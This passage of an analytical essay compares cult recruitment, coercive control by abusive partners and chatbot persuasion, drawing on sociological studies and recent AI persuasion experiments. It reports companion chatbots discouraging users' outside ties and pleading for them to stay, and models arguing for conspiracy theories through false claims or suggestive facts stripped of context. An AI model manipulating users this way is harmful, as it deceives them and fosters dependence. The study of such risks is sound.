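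Barker (2018) argues in *The Unification Church* that the religious teaching also drew a considerable number of the young people who joined, and that outsiders commonly overlooked its appeal. Her earlier questionnaires, which according to British Religion in Numbers covered 224 members and 217 workshop guests, showed differences in outlook and feelings between those who joined and those who only visited. Everyone at a workshop received the attention, so attention alone cannot explain why one guest in ten joined and the rest did not.

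### Why friends recruit better than strangers

Miss Lee's first converts already knew one another. A young housewife took up her ideas first, and two close friends from the neighbourhood followed. One of the friends brought her husband, who brought a man he worked with. Most later conversions also happened through friendships.

In 1980, Stark and another sociologist, William Sims Bainbridge, published figures that show how large this advantage can be. In records from a Mormon mission in Washington State, about one in a thousand door-to-door approaches led to a conversion, compared with about half when missionaries first met the person in the home of a Mormon friend or relative.

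The gap somewhat exaggerates the effect of friendship, because people who agree to meet missionaries at a friend's house are probably already interested. The friend has also put in time that isn't in the missionaries' records. At the time, the Mormon church advised members to befriend their neighbours first and bring up religion much later, so the friend may have spent months on dinners and favours before a conversion that took the missionaries a few evenings.

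Love bombing can be seen as an attempt to produce such a friendship in a weekend. The church recruited mainly among strangers, and members tried to substitute intense affection for years of friendship. Barker's and Galanter's figures suggest that this worked much better than knocking on doors but much worse than recruitment by a real friend, although workshop guests are hardly comparable to people answering their doors.

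A chatbot begins as a stranger, but someone who has talked to it every evening for a year may no longer see it as one, and it might then have some of a friend's influence. It would still lack a friend's social connections. Each of Miss Lee's early converts helped her reach the next, but growing close to a chatbot does not introduce it to a person's workmates.

### The dispute over brainwashing

In the 1970s many parents could not understand why an educated son or daughter would give up a career to sell flowers for Moon, and "brainwashing" seemed to explain it. Some paid "deprogrammers" tens of thousands of dollars to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they renounced the group.

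The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Conversion* explains that the theory came from studies of communist China, American prisoners in the Korean War and Stalin's purge trials. Its supporters combined this work with an older assumption that something was wrong with people drawn to such religions. The analogy was weak from the start because the Chinese and Korean captors held many of their subjects by force.

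Most sociologists of religion rejected the theory. Barker argued that the technique was neither irresistible nor irreversible, since nine in ten guests resisted it and most converts left within two years. Lofland came to stress the convert's own part and urged researchers to study "how people go about converting themselves". Robbins, in *Constructing Cultist “Mind Control”*, went further and treated the accusation of mind control as a cover for other conflicts between the movements and established groups and institutions. He may well be right about why the accusation spread, but it could still be accurate even if it served somebody's interests.

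The strongest reply came from another sociologist, Benjamin Zablocki, in the late 1990s. He argued that both sides were wrong to focus on recruitment. As he used the term, brainwashing explains how some groups keep existing members, by making it psychologically very hard to leave. The number of guests who turn down the first invitation is therefore irrelevant to his claim. A group might recruit by ordinary means, lose most of its recruits early and still have a profound hold on the few who remain.

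Clinicians who treated former members had seen the damage such a hold could do, but their patients were an unusual sample. In a survey of former cult members by Flo Conway and colleagues, which helped to form the clinical view, 44% came from the Unification Church and 70% had been through deprogramming. In a later survey, the figures were 5% and 13%. Deprogramming could involve being locked in a room for days with someone who insisted that the member had been brainwashed, and people who went through this may well remember their time in the group differently from those who left on their own.

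Barker's figures refute the popular theory that the church could capture almost anybody who came to a workshop. They are weaker evidence against Zablocki's theory, because the fact that most members left freely shows that leaving was possible, but reveals little about how hard it was for them or why the others stayed. Zablocki's theory is weakened more by the problem that great difficulty in leaving is hard to distinguish from ordinary devotion, since people also find it painful to leave a marriage or a monastery.

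The distinction between recruiting people and keeping them is still useful for chatbots. The church kept fewer than 4% of its London guests, and its Western membership probably never exceeded a few thousand in the late 1970s and 1980s. A chatbot with ten million users could lose 96% of them and still have 400,000. There is no reason to expect the same percentage for a chatbot, but a high refusal rate is much less reassuring when the operator loses almost nothing with each refusal.

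### Whether the attention or the group did the work

Lofland and Stark's converts needed access to members every day and sometimes every hour. A chatbot can offer that much contact to a million people, which no church could. One of Miss Lee's converts, a former graduate student, admitted that he had not reconciled the doctrine with his intellect, but said she "keeps answering more and more questions" and so the holes he saw in it were closing. A language model instructed to defend a doctrine could likewise keep answering for as long as a convert had questions.

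In the church, though, attention always came with a group. Lofland and Stark noted that even in the earliest days, converts needed intensive contact with one another as well as with Miss Lee. When one wavered, others were there to steady them. At Camp K, the group influenced Galanti in a small way that a single companion, however devoted, could not have. On the Saturday evening, the people in her group took turns saying what they had liked best about the day. She had liked the volleyball, but everyone before her had named something spiritual, so she said she had enjoyed meeting nice people, though nobody had asked her to change her answer.

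The church also pooled its members' attention. In love bombing, many persuaders focus on one person, whereas a chatbot is a single persuader that can talk to many people at once. Part of love bombing's force may come from the number of people who seem to agree, since a dozen compliments are more convincing from a dozen people than from one. Software could imitate this to some extent. The fake dating apps that Anthropic disrupted used thousands of AI personas, and an operator could fill a chat group with invented believers. It is unclear whether such a group would be as influential as a real one, especially if the target asks to meet a member.

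A shared house is harder for a chatbot to imitate. Guests spent all day among believers, away from anyone who might laugh at the doctrine. At 16 waking hours a day, Galanti's two and a half days at the camp came to about 40 hours. The volunteers in Gressel and colleagues' trial had to message each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. At that minimum, they would need more than five months to reach 40 hours with one partner, and they could talk to anyone else in between. A heavy user of a companion chatbot might reach 40 hours in a couple of weeks, but a job, a family or at least other apps would still compete for their attention. How far chatbot use isolates people is a separate question, but a chatbot cannot physically take its users away from other people.

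The demands that a group makes may matter as much as what it gives. According to Virginia Commonwealth University's summary of the sociologist Rosabeth Kanter's work, members of communal groups become committed partly by giving things up for the group. The church's members handed over their wages, lived together and spent their free time recruiting. Somebody who has done that for a year has strong reasons to go on believing it was worthwhile. The UFO cult in Greil and Rudy's comparison is consistent with this, since it secured heavy commitment with little interaction among its members. Users may come to need a chatbot that responds at any hour for $20 a month, but they do not usually make comparable sacrifices for it, such as giving up their careers.

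None of this research can measure how much of the effect was due to attention alone, because no one assigned some guests only a devoted companion and others only a group. Lofland and Stark repeatedly observed that people became attached to particular members before they accepted the doctrine, which suggests that attention mattered. But the attachment seldom led to full commitment until the person lived among believers, which suggests that the group mattered too. Attention may have made people willing to stay, and the group may have changed what they believed and did. If so, a chatbot working alone would produce attachment much more readily than conversion.

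A chatbot working for a movement is more worrying, because it could do the befriending and leave the dinners, the house and the demands to people. It might also ease the shortage of willing guests that seems to have held back the London church, since many people already talk to chatbots by choice. But the movement would still have to reveal itself eventually, and a person who had grown fond of a patient chatbot might react badly on learning that it had been recruiting them. Those who accepted the invitation anyway would need beds, meals and human company, and providing these would take members' time, as it did in 1979.

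## Surveillance and attrition in abusive relationships

The Unification Church divided the work of winning a convert among many members, but an abusive partner usually concentrates on one person and does most of the work himself, sometimes for decades. Police and courts long overlooked the abuser's work because they treated domestic abuse as a series of separate assaults. Evan Stark, an American sociologist who helped to found an early women's shelter, argued in *Coercive Control* (2007) that police and courts therefore missed most of what happened to many abused women.

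### Stark's theory

Stark distinguished coercion from control. Coercion is the use of force or threats to make someone do something or stop doing it. Control works indirectly, by taking away what a person would need in order to refuse, such as money, transport or friends. Stark called the result of combining the two a "condition of unfreedom", which victims experience as entrapment (Stark and Hester, 2019).

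An abuser may isolate his partner, intimidate her and degrade her with insults or humiliating rules. But Stark thought abusers controlled their partners mainly through the "micro-regulation of everyday behaviors", a phrase from his book that Veteran Feminists of America's *Evan Stark Obit* (2024) quotes. He meant behaviour that people associate with women's roles, such as how they dress, cook, clean and look after children.

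Most cases of coercive control include violence, but Stark and Hester estimate that perhaps a third involve no notable violent incidents. Control without violence can still be dangerous. Stark and Hester describe research on 965 separated couples in court-ordered mediation in Arizona. Among the women who reported forced sex, escalating violence or threats to their lives after the separation, 80% had experienced moderate to high coercive control during the marriage but little or no physical violence.

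England and Wales made coercive control a crime in 2015. Section 76 of the Serious Crime Act applies to a person who repeatedly or continuously controls or coerces a partner or relative, if this has a "serious effect" that the offender knows or ought to know about. The effect is serious if the behaviour makes the victim fear violence on at least two occasions, or causes them serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts their daily life. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Domestic Abuse Act 2021 extended the offence to former partners who live apart from the victim. Scotland's 2018 law does not require proof that the victim suffered these effects.

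Critics warned that police and courts, used to dealing with single incidents, would struggle to prove a pattern. From January 2016 to June 2017, police made 3,937 arrests under section 76, and only 666 (17%) led to a charge.

### The labour of control

Regulating another person's day takes a lot of time. Stark's examples include food logs and "beeper games", which abusers played with pagers. For *Slowly, Over Time, You Completely Lose Yourself*, Kassing and Collins (2025) collected written accounts from 15 Australian women. One woman's partner tracked her phone, kept asking where she was, read her accounts and wrote to people online pretending to be her. Another woman's partner made her walk behind him at a 45-degree angle. He occasionally swung an arm back to check that she was there, and clicked his fingers if she had strayed.

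Women can do this to men too. In *Experiences and Impacts of Intimate Partner Violence Against Men in Northern Ireland*, some men described having to account for their whereabouts at all times, even at work. The Australian women's accounts show how much of the abuse consisted of watching, questioning and correcting, but not how common each practice is, because the women volunteered through a support group.

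In *Patterns*, Mouat, Coombes and colleagues present one New Zealand woman's story. Her partner had asked her out repeatedly before she agreed. When her sister came home from overseas, he sent so many messages during the family's party that her relatives told her to get off her phone. When she later asked for two months apart, he wrote to her within a day. He often got his way by continuing until it was easier for her to give in. *How Does Barbe-Bleue Subjugate His Wives?*, a review of research on the coercion of women, lists the fear that persistence causes as a separate form of coercion. Persistence can also work without fear. One of the Australian women gradually stopped arranging to see her friends because she was tired of justifying why she liked them.

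An abuser who makes six five-minute calls a day and asks questions for half an hour each evening spends 365 hours a year on one person. Treating ten people this way would take ten hours a day, but few abusers want to control that many. A swindler who saves an hour can look for another victim, whereas a jealous husband will probably spend it on the same wife. The limits on an abuser's time therefore protect the person he already controls, by giving her some unsupervised hours in which she might call a friend or plan to leave. More attention would tighten his control over her without necessarily adding any victims.

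### How abusers save effort

Abusers can make the victim do much of the work. If he demands a food log, she has to keep the records, and a message asking where she is takes him seconds to send but may take her several minutes to answer. Eventually she may enforce the rules herself. Stark and Hester mention a man, convicted under section 76, whose partner had stopped wearing make-up or doing her hair to avoid provoking his jealousy. The woman in *Patterns* describes living on "autopilot", doing exactly what her partner told her because questioning him had hurt too much.

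Punishment also reduces the amount of watching that an abuser has to do. Economists who study law enforcement reason that a rule deters people when

chance of discovery × cost of the punishment > benefit of breaking the rule.

Suppose that, on some scale, a woman values seeing a friend at 1 and her partner's rage at -50. If he discovers slightly more than one visit in fifty, the visits are no longer worth the risk. Fear is not really a calculation like this, and unpredictable anger probably adds to it, because she cannot tell which of her actions will set him off. The man in *Patterns* sometimes punished his partner by not writing for days, which took none of his time. She flinched whenever her phone vibrated but couldn't put it down.

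Relatives can help an abuser monitor and wear down a partner, and a household of in-laws can supervise a woman for longer than a husband with a job can. When the couple in *Patterns* quarrelled, the man's parents called a family meeting and told the woman to stop being so sensitive. *Prevalence of domestic violence against women in informal settlements in Mumbai, India* describes a survey in which 35% of women reported at least one controlling behaviour. One in ten always had someone with her when she went out. The women said such restrictions came more often from their husbands' families than from their husbands.

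Phones and trackers let an abuser monitor a partner from a distance. According to *An Evidence Synthesis of Covert Online Strategies Regarding Intimate Partner Violence*, researchers often report monitoring as the most common form of partner abuse through technology. The tools have included caller identification, fax machines, phones and location services. In *Adolescents’ Experiences of Cyber-Dating Abuse and the Pattern of Abuse Through Technology*, a review of studies, a 13-year-old girl says "they'll always find a way to get to you".

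Researchers call this sense of constant presence "omnipresence". *Speaking Through Silence*, an interview study of abused women, adds the term "unipresence" for an abuser's attempt to be the only person in a woman's thoughts. Both can work when the abuser isn't watching. If a woman's phone might report her location at any moment, she has to behave as though it always does. The woman in *Patterns* felt supervised on holiday on another continent, although she describes receiving only disapproving messages from him there.

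A tracker only collects information. Until recently, a person had to look at the map, read the messages and decide what to do.

### Attachment to an abuser

Many victims remain attached to the person who abuses them. In 1981 the psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter proposed a theory of "traumatic bonding", in which this attachment forms because one person has much more power than the other and cruelty alternates with kindness.

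Reyes's *Traumatic Bonding* sets out how learning theory would explain the effect. The abuser punishes the victim severely. When she complies, he stops, and her relief makes her more likely to comply next time. Then he becomes affectionate, whatever she does. Experiments have repeatedly found that behaviour rewarded only some of the time persists longer after the rewards end than behaviour rewarded every time. A victim who has lived through many bad spells followed by good ones may therefore keep waiting for the next good one. Isolation strengthens the bond because it leaves the abuser as her only source of comfort.

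Dutton and Painter tested the theory in *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships* (1993). They assessed 75 women who had recently left abusive partners, then again six months later. Fifty of the partners had been physically violent. After six months, the women's attachment had fallen by only about 27%. The total amount of abuse, how intermittent it was and how unequal power was in the relationship together accounted for 55% of the variation in attachment between the women at that point.

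This is a strong association, but the women were describing relationships that had already ended, and their feelings may have affected their memories. Because all of them had left abusive partners, the study could compare more and less intermittent abuse but could not compare abuse with steady kindness, the comparison that matters for chatbots.

Lesiak and Gelsthorpe (2025), in *The Invisible Abuser*, interviewed 18 women in Britain who had stayed with abusive men out of love. All were financially independent, many had lived apart from their partners, and none had faced captivity or threats for leaving. They still felt a strong compulsion to go back, which many compared to addiction, and three had moved to another city to avoid going back. One woman could not recall any moment of great happiness from 12 years with a husband who did not abuse her, but could list a hundred from the abusive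 relationship that followed. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe conclude that alternating cruelty and affection can bind someone without physical or financial constraint. They recruited only women who already felt this way, so the interviews cannot show how often it happens.

Chatbots usually treat users much more consistently. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), an analysis of real conversations, found that companion chatbots mirror users' emotions from moment to moment, and links this to training that rewards agreeableness and empathy. A reliably kind chatbot gives comfort, but not relief from cruelty it inflicted itself. Traumatic bonding theory would therefore predict a calmer attachment than the one Lesiak and Gelsthorpe's interviewees described, with less craving and a faster decline once the kindness stopped. The attachment could still be strong, because people also become deeply attached to parents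 and friends who treat them well, and the theory isn't meant to explain those bonds.

Chatbots are not perfectly steady, either. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 114 conversations donated by adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. When one user told Replika about a spouse's infidelity, it asked for the user's name, and the user angrily demanded that it pretend to be human for once. Users were distressed by such lapses in eight of the conversations. These lapses can hurt users, but they do not teach them to obey.

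### How far the analogy with chatbots goes

Some writers have described companion chatbots in terms of abuse. Tech Policy Press' *Against the Corporate Capture of Human Connection* calls the boom in these products "more akin to corporate coercive control" than to a cure for loneliness. *AI Companions and Family Law* argues that AI companions can be emotionally abusive and that regulators must consider users' attachment to them. The table compares an abusive partner with a typical companion chatbot on each element of Stark's theory and on the other features discussed above.

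| | Abusive partner | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Constant presence | Takes effort, relatives or devices | Comes with the product |
| Intimate knowledge | Comes from living together and from spying | Comes mostly from what the user confides |
| Isolation | Can forbid, sabotage or punish contact with others | Can discourage contact with others |
| Degradation | Insults and humiliating rules | Possible, but at odds with a product that sells warmth |
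| Regulation of daily life | Sets rules and checks them | Gives advice and relies largely on the user's own reports |
| Intimidation | Can carry out threats | Ordinarily cannot carry out threats |
| Control of money | Can take wages or refuse cash | Ordinarily limited to the price of a subscription |
| Consequences of leaving | May include violence, poverty or homelessness | Loss of the companion |

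The resemblance is closest in the first two rows. Stark and Hester note that each abuser tailors the abuse to what he knows about his partner, and users tell companion chatbots a great deal about themselves.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots also discourage outside ties. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), which classifies harmful behaviour by Replika, lists the message "I'll do anything to make you stay with me" as an example of control. Some companion chatbots also try to prolong the conversation when users say goodbye. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes how a companion could send anxious messages, object to time spent offline and react badly when the user mentions other people. It argues that constant availability would intensify the resulting dependence. It also describes a Florida teenager who became increasingly isolated while talking to a possessive Character.AI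 chatbot and later killed himself. His mother's lawsuit alleges that he had come to experience the chatbot as a romantic partner.

A chatbot's possessive messages can read just like an abusive partner's, but the partner can punish disobedience, while the chatbot can ordinarily only make the user feel guilty. Deterrence depends on both detection and punishment, so although a chatbot could in principle notice every mention of a friend, this would give it little power. Guilt does influence people, especially lonely or very young ones, but it depends on their attachment to the chatbot and weakens if that attachment does.

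*The Measurement of Domestic Abuse* asked survivors how a crime survey should describe coercive control. One man said that many people have preferences about how their partner does the housework. He thought it became abuse when one partner inspected the other's work and the other feared the consequences of getting it wrong. On this view, a chatbot that criticises a user's plans every day may be manipulative or tiresome, but it is not coercive unless the user has reason to fear it.

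Nguyen and colleagues found loss of autonomy in only two of the 114 conversations they studied, and a violation of the user's boundaries in one. These counts are less reassuring than they seem, because coercive control develops over months or years, and half of the donors whose records had usable dates had chat histories that covered less than three hours. People in the most troubling relationships with a chatbot may also have been less willing to share their conversations.

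Stark was cautious about extending the concept of coercive control. He tied the coercive control of women to inequality between the sexes, and thought there was too little evidence to say how it worked in same-sex couples. His co-author Marianne Hester was more willing than he was to extend it, after a British survey of 746 LGBT people, with follow-up interviews, had found coercive control in same-sex relationships. Comparable evidence for chatbots would have to show people reorganising their daily lives because they feared a chatbot.

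The phrase "corporate coercive control" makes more sense if the company is the abuser. A company can raise the price of a companion, change its personality or shut it down, and an attached user can do little about it. This imbalance of power is one of the two conditions for traumatic bonding. But companies have mostly used this power to keep and charge customers. "Exploitation" describes this better, since the company has no obvious interest in controlling how a user dresses or cooks. Section 76 does not cover the chatbot either, because the offender must be a person who is the victim's partner or relative.

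### Abusers who use AI

The situation is different when an abuser uses AI himself, because he can already punish his partner. The software only has to help with the watching and the messages, which his limited time used to restrict. He may have a job and too many of her messages to read, but a program can go through them while he works or sleeps. In the formula, AI could raise the chance of discovery with almost no effort from him, while the punishment stays as severe as before.

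In *Chapter One*, a survivor who writes as jessmaeve describes something similar. Her partner began by using AI for what he called "analysis" of her, and the transcripts and prompts reinforced his suspicions and gave him a script for controlling her. She calls such tools "an extra set of hands in the work of control". This is one account from a personal newsletter, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

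She also calls AI an "echo chamber" for the abuser. The parents in *Patterns* took their son's side, but relatives and friends sometimes refuse to, or get tired of hearing about it. A chatbot that is given only the abuser's version, and whose training rewards agreeableness, may be less likely to object. The abuser could then get support without having to persuade other people, and without facing the disapproval that might have made him stop.

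AI could also write the messages, as it already does for workers in scam compounds. This would probably add less to an abuser's power than help with surveillance would. The man in *Patterns* sent a constant stream of messages without AI, and they frightened his partner because of what he might do next.

Victims use chatbots too. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) describes a woman who has given up arguing and asks an AI assistant to draft the letter her partner expects. She wants the letter to apologise for her refusal, admit that the fault was hers and promise to leave her location switched on. An assistant that just writes the letter saves her effort, and perhaps a bad evening, but it also helps her comply. The paper cites an expert review of four models' answers to questions about abuse through technology, which found that 60% of the answers lacked critical safety warnings. Two of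 the models were built for victims of partner violence. A better answer could give an isolated woman an outside opinion when nobody else is awake, provided her partner does not read the conversation.

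## Speed and volume within one conversation

Swindlers, recruiters and abusive partners work on the same person for weeks or years, but effort also limits what a persuader can do in a single conversation. Someone arguing by text has to remember a fact, see how it helps the case and type it out while the other person waits. A language model does all of this almost instantly. The best evidence on how much this speed helps comes from experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues that compared AI models with canvassers and debaters.

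### AI against paid experts

The four experiments comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. A program randomly matched them with a person or an AI model, and they weren't told which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The effects below are changes in average agreement compared with the control group, in percentage points.

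Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 132 ordinary members of an online survey panel and three groups selected for skill or experience, who competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The first group was 87 of the best performers in a four-round tournament among 1,154 panel members. The second was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals by vote, picking those they expected to argue most persuasively. The third group was canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

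| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Extra incentives and preparation | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | £12 | £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 | About £8 per conversation, depending on results | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Debaters | £30 | About £8.50 per conversation; 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | £30 | About £10 per conversation; 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
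| Professional canvassers | £140 | The proposals a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI models shifted opinion by about 13 points on average. The highest estimate for any of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

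Older studies found more modest effects. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025, in which AI was about as persuasive as people on average. Results varied widely, mostly with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

Tiredness does not seem to have held the humans back. Many of them had several conversations in a row, and their results did not get worse as they went on. So patience explains little here, though it matters a great deal in a fraud lasting months.

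In the fourth experiment, participants could give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus after the conversation. The canvassers worked for a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give than the canvassers did, but most of the difference came from larger gifts. People part easily with a pound they have just received for filling in a survey, so the result does not show that an AI would do equally well with regular donations or life savings.

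### Slowing the AI down

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways to close the gap. They first coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place at any point. The debaters then wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

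The other way was to slow the AI to the debaters' pace of about 55 words every 92 seconds, instead of 294 words almost at once. Its lead over the coached debaters then disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The slowed AI did 4.2 points worse than the same models at full speed.

Conversations with the fast AI averaged 6.5 exchanges and those with the slowed AI 6.4, so the fast AI's lead cannot come from keeping participants engaged for more exchanges. The fast AI wrote far more in each exchange, for a total of roughly 1,900 words per conversation compared with 350.

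The slowed models still had everything they had learned in training and could still respond to whatever the participant wrote. These abilities were enough to match champion debaters, but the models beat them only at full throughput.

The experiments may therefore have partly measured typing speed. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, while most people speak at roughly 150. They could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. On the telephone or the doorstep, a human could say several times as much, and an AI could not usefully talk faster than the listener can follow. The AI's lead might well shrink in spoken conversation, but all the experiments used text. Romance fraud and much chatbot companionship also happen mainly by text, so this limitation matters less for them than for door-to-door political campaigning.

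### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think that speed helps because it lets the AI make more factual claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers found no reliable difference between humans and AI.

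Participants' ratings supported the same conclusion. Those who talked to the slowed AI rated it about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only six or seven points lower for feeling understood and enjoying the conversation.

The idea came from an earlier and much larger set of experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They gave the models one of eight instructions at random. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Two techniques that work for human campaigners did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of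 the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the versions tested.

Newer models seem to make more claims without extra prompting. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion prompt as the 2025 experiments on 60 of the same issues and reported 2.01 claims per message, up from 0.70. The newer model is the most likely reason, although nobody tested the two models side by side.

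However, the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. The coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, judging by how much coaching raised the figure. The slowed AI made 12 and did no better. When the AI was cut from 37 claims to 12, its effect fell by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each halving. At that rate, the slowed AI should have beaten the coached debaters by three or four points. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or the slowing hurt the AI in some other way. A wait of a minute and a half may annoy people, and it gives them time to think of objections.

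Fresh and Shin (2026) point out in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* that researchers can randomly assign people to a type of conversation, but not to what is said in it, because both sides produce that together. A chatbot instructed to be rude will have a calmer conversation with a therapist than with an internet troll. Similarly, a curious participant may ask more questions, hear more claims and be easier to convince anyway. Comparing averages across randomly assigned groups, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, removes much of this problem, but fast and slow AI may still differ in something besides the claims they make.

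Claims also seem to matter much less for what people do than for what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after a conversation with an AI. In the second of two experiments, talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Of the eight instructions tested, the one to concentrate on information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures (16.2 points). The best at getting signatures (23.7 points) let the model combine all the other strategies. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The donation experiment did not include a slowed AI, so nobody knows whether the AI was better at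 fundraising than the canvassers because of its speed.

### What attentiveness adds

Attentiveness to the individual may matter much less than volume. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising the AI's arguments. The simplest gave the model the participant's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. The others trained models on such information together with personal details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. This gives little support to fears that AI will persuade people by exploiting detailed profiles of them, at least for political arguments.

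But these experiments measured the value of knowing about a person beforehand. Every model, personalised or not, could read the participant's messages and answer them. None of the experiments included an AI that wrote just as much but ignored what the participant said, so they did not measure how much this responsiveness contributes. In the nearest comparison, conversations with one model were 41% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, and conversations with another were 52% more persuasive. The conversations also contained far more text, so volume could account for some or all of the difference.

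Attentiveness may matter more when a persuader needs trust. In the romance-baiting trial, the AI sent short messages at roughly human speed and won more trust than its human rivals. The relationship had a week to develop, and neither the AI nor the humans were trying to win a policy argument.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Chatbots can also correct false beliefs by producing relevant facts quickly. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, then discussed it with a model that argued against it. Belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in two experiments. A standard deviation measures how widely people differ, and an effect of 0.2 usually counts as small. The effect remained two months later.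 This surprised many researchers because corrections usually have modest effects on committed believers, and a common view was that such beliefs serve psychological or social needs that evidence does not address.

The result alone could not show why the conversations worked. People might have trusted the AI as a neutral source, its politeness might have made them less defensive, or it might have worn down their objections. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these features one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 American adults.

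| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
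| **Second experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One message tailored to the participant's belief | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that made a clear difference. Without them, the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, which had little effect. Seeing the AI as a neutral machine probably didn't matter much either, since in a related trial by Esther Boissin and colleagues, the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

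Most comparisons in the experiments could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the persuasive effect, so they could have missed moderate differences. This may explain why telling people about the AI's aim made no detectable difference here, whereas *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion.

The short replies halved the number of words and cut the claims from 26 to 18 per conversation without any detectable loss of persuasion, but volume may still matter. This cut was much milder than the one Hackenburg and colleagues made, and it involved no delay. At 2.6 points per halving of claims, it should have reduced persuasion by about 1.5 points, far too little for the trial to detect reliably. The AI also kept most of its evidence when it had to be brief, and dropped much of the friendly and rhetorical material.

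A single message kept an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation, even though the AI had no chance to answer objections or build rapport. Most of the benefit apparently came from finding good evidence against a particular person's belief, which requires an AI to pay attention to that person only once. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might do about as well if they had the same evidence. Few people have it, because a believer might bring up anything from the moon landings to the Kennedy assassination.

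### True and false claims

When an AI persuades by supplying evidence, listeners may not be able to tell whether that evidence is invented. In the contest with the human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the partner had made things up. In the 2025 experiments, when one version of GPT-4o concentrated on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

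In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans across four experiments each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version had similar effects. Participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative than the one that debunked it.

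The models did not need to lie to do this. Of three newer models that mostly obeyed the instruction to promote the theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief the most (23.2 points), even though a smaller share of its claims were false (41%, compared with more than 80% for Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro). When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its promotion of conspiracy theories raised belief by just 4.6 points, while its debunking remained about as effective as before. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model declined to argue for the theory or ended up arguing against it. In the other conversations, it kept nearly two-thirds of its usual effect by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, a tactic that a fact-checker would find hard to object to.

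A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level, although people deceived by a real propagandist will seldom get such a correction minutes later. Debunking conversations also made people much less willing to post in support of a theory, while promotion made them only slightly more willing. One model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories and lowered belief by 14 points when told to raise it.

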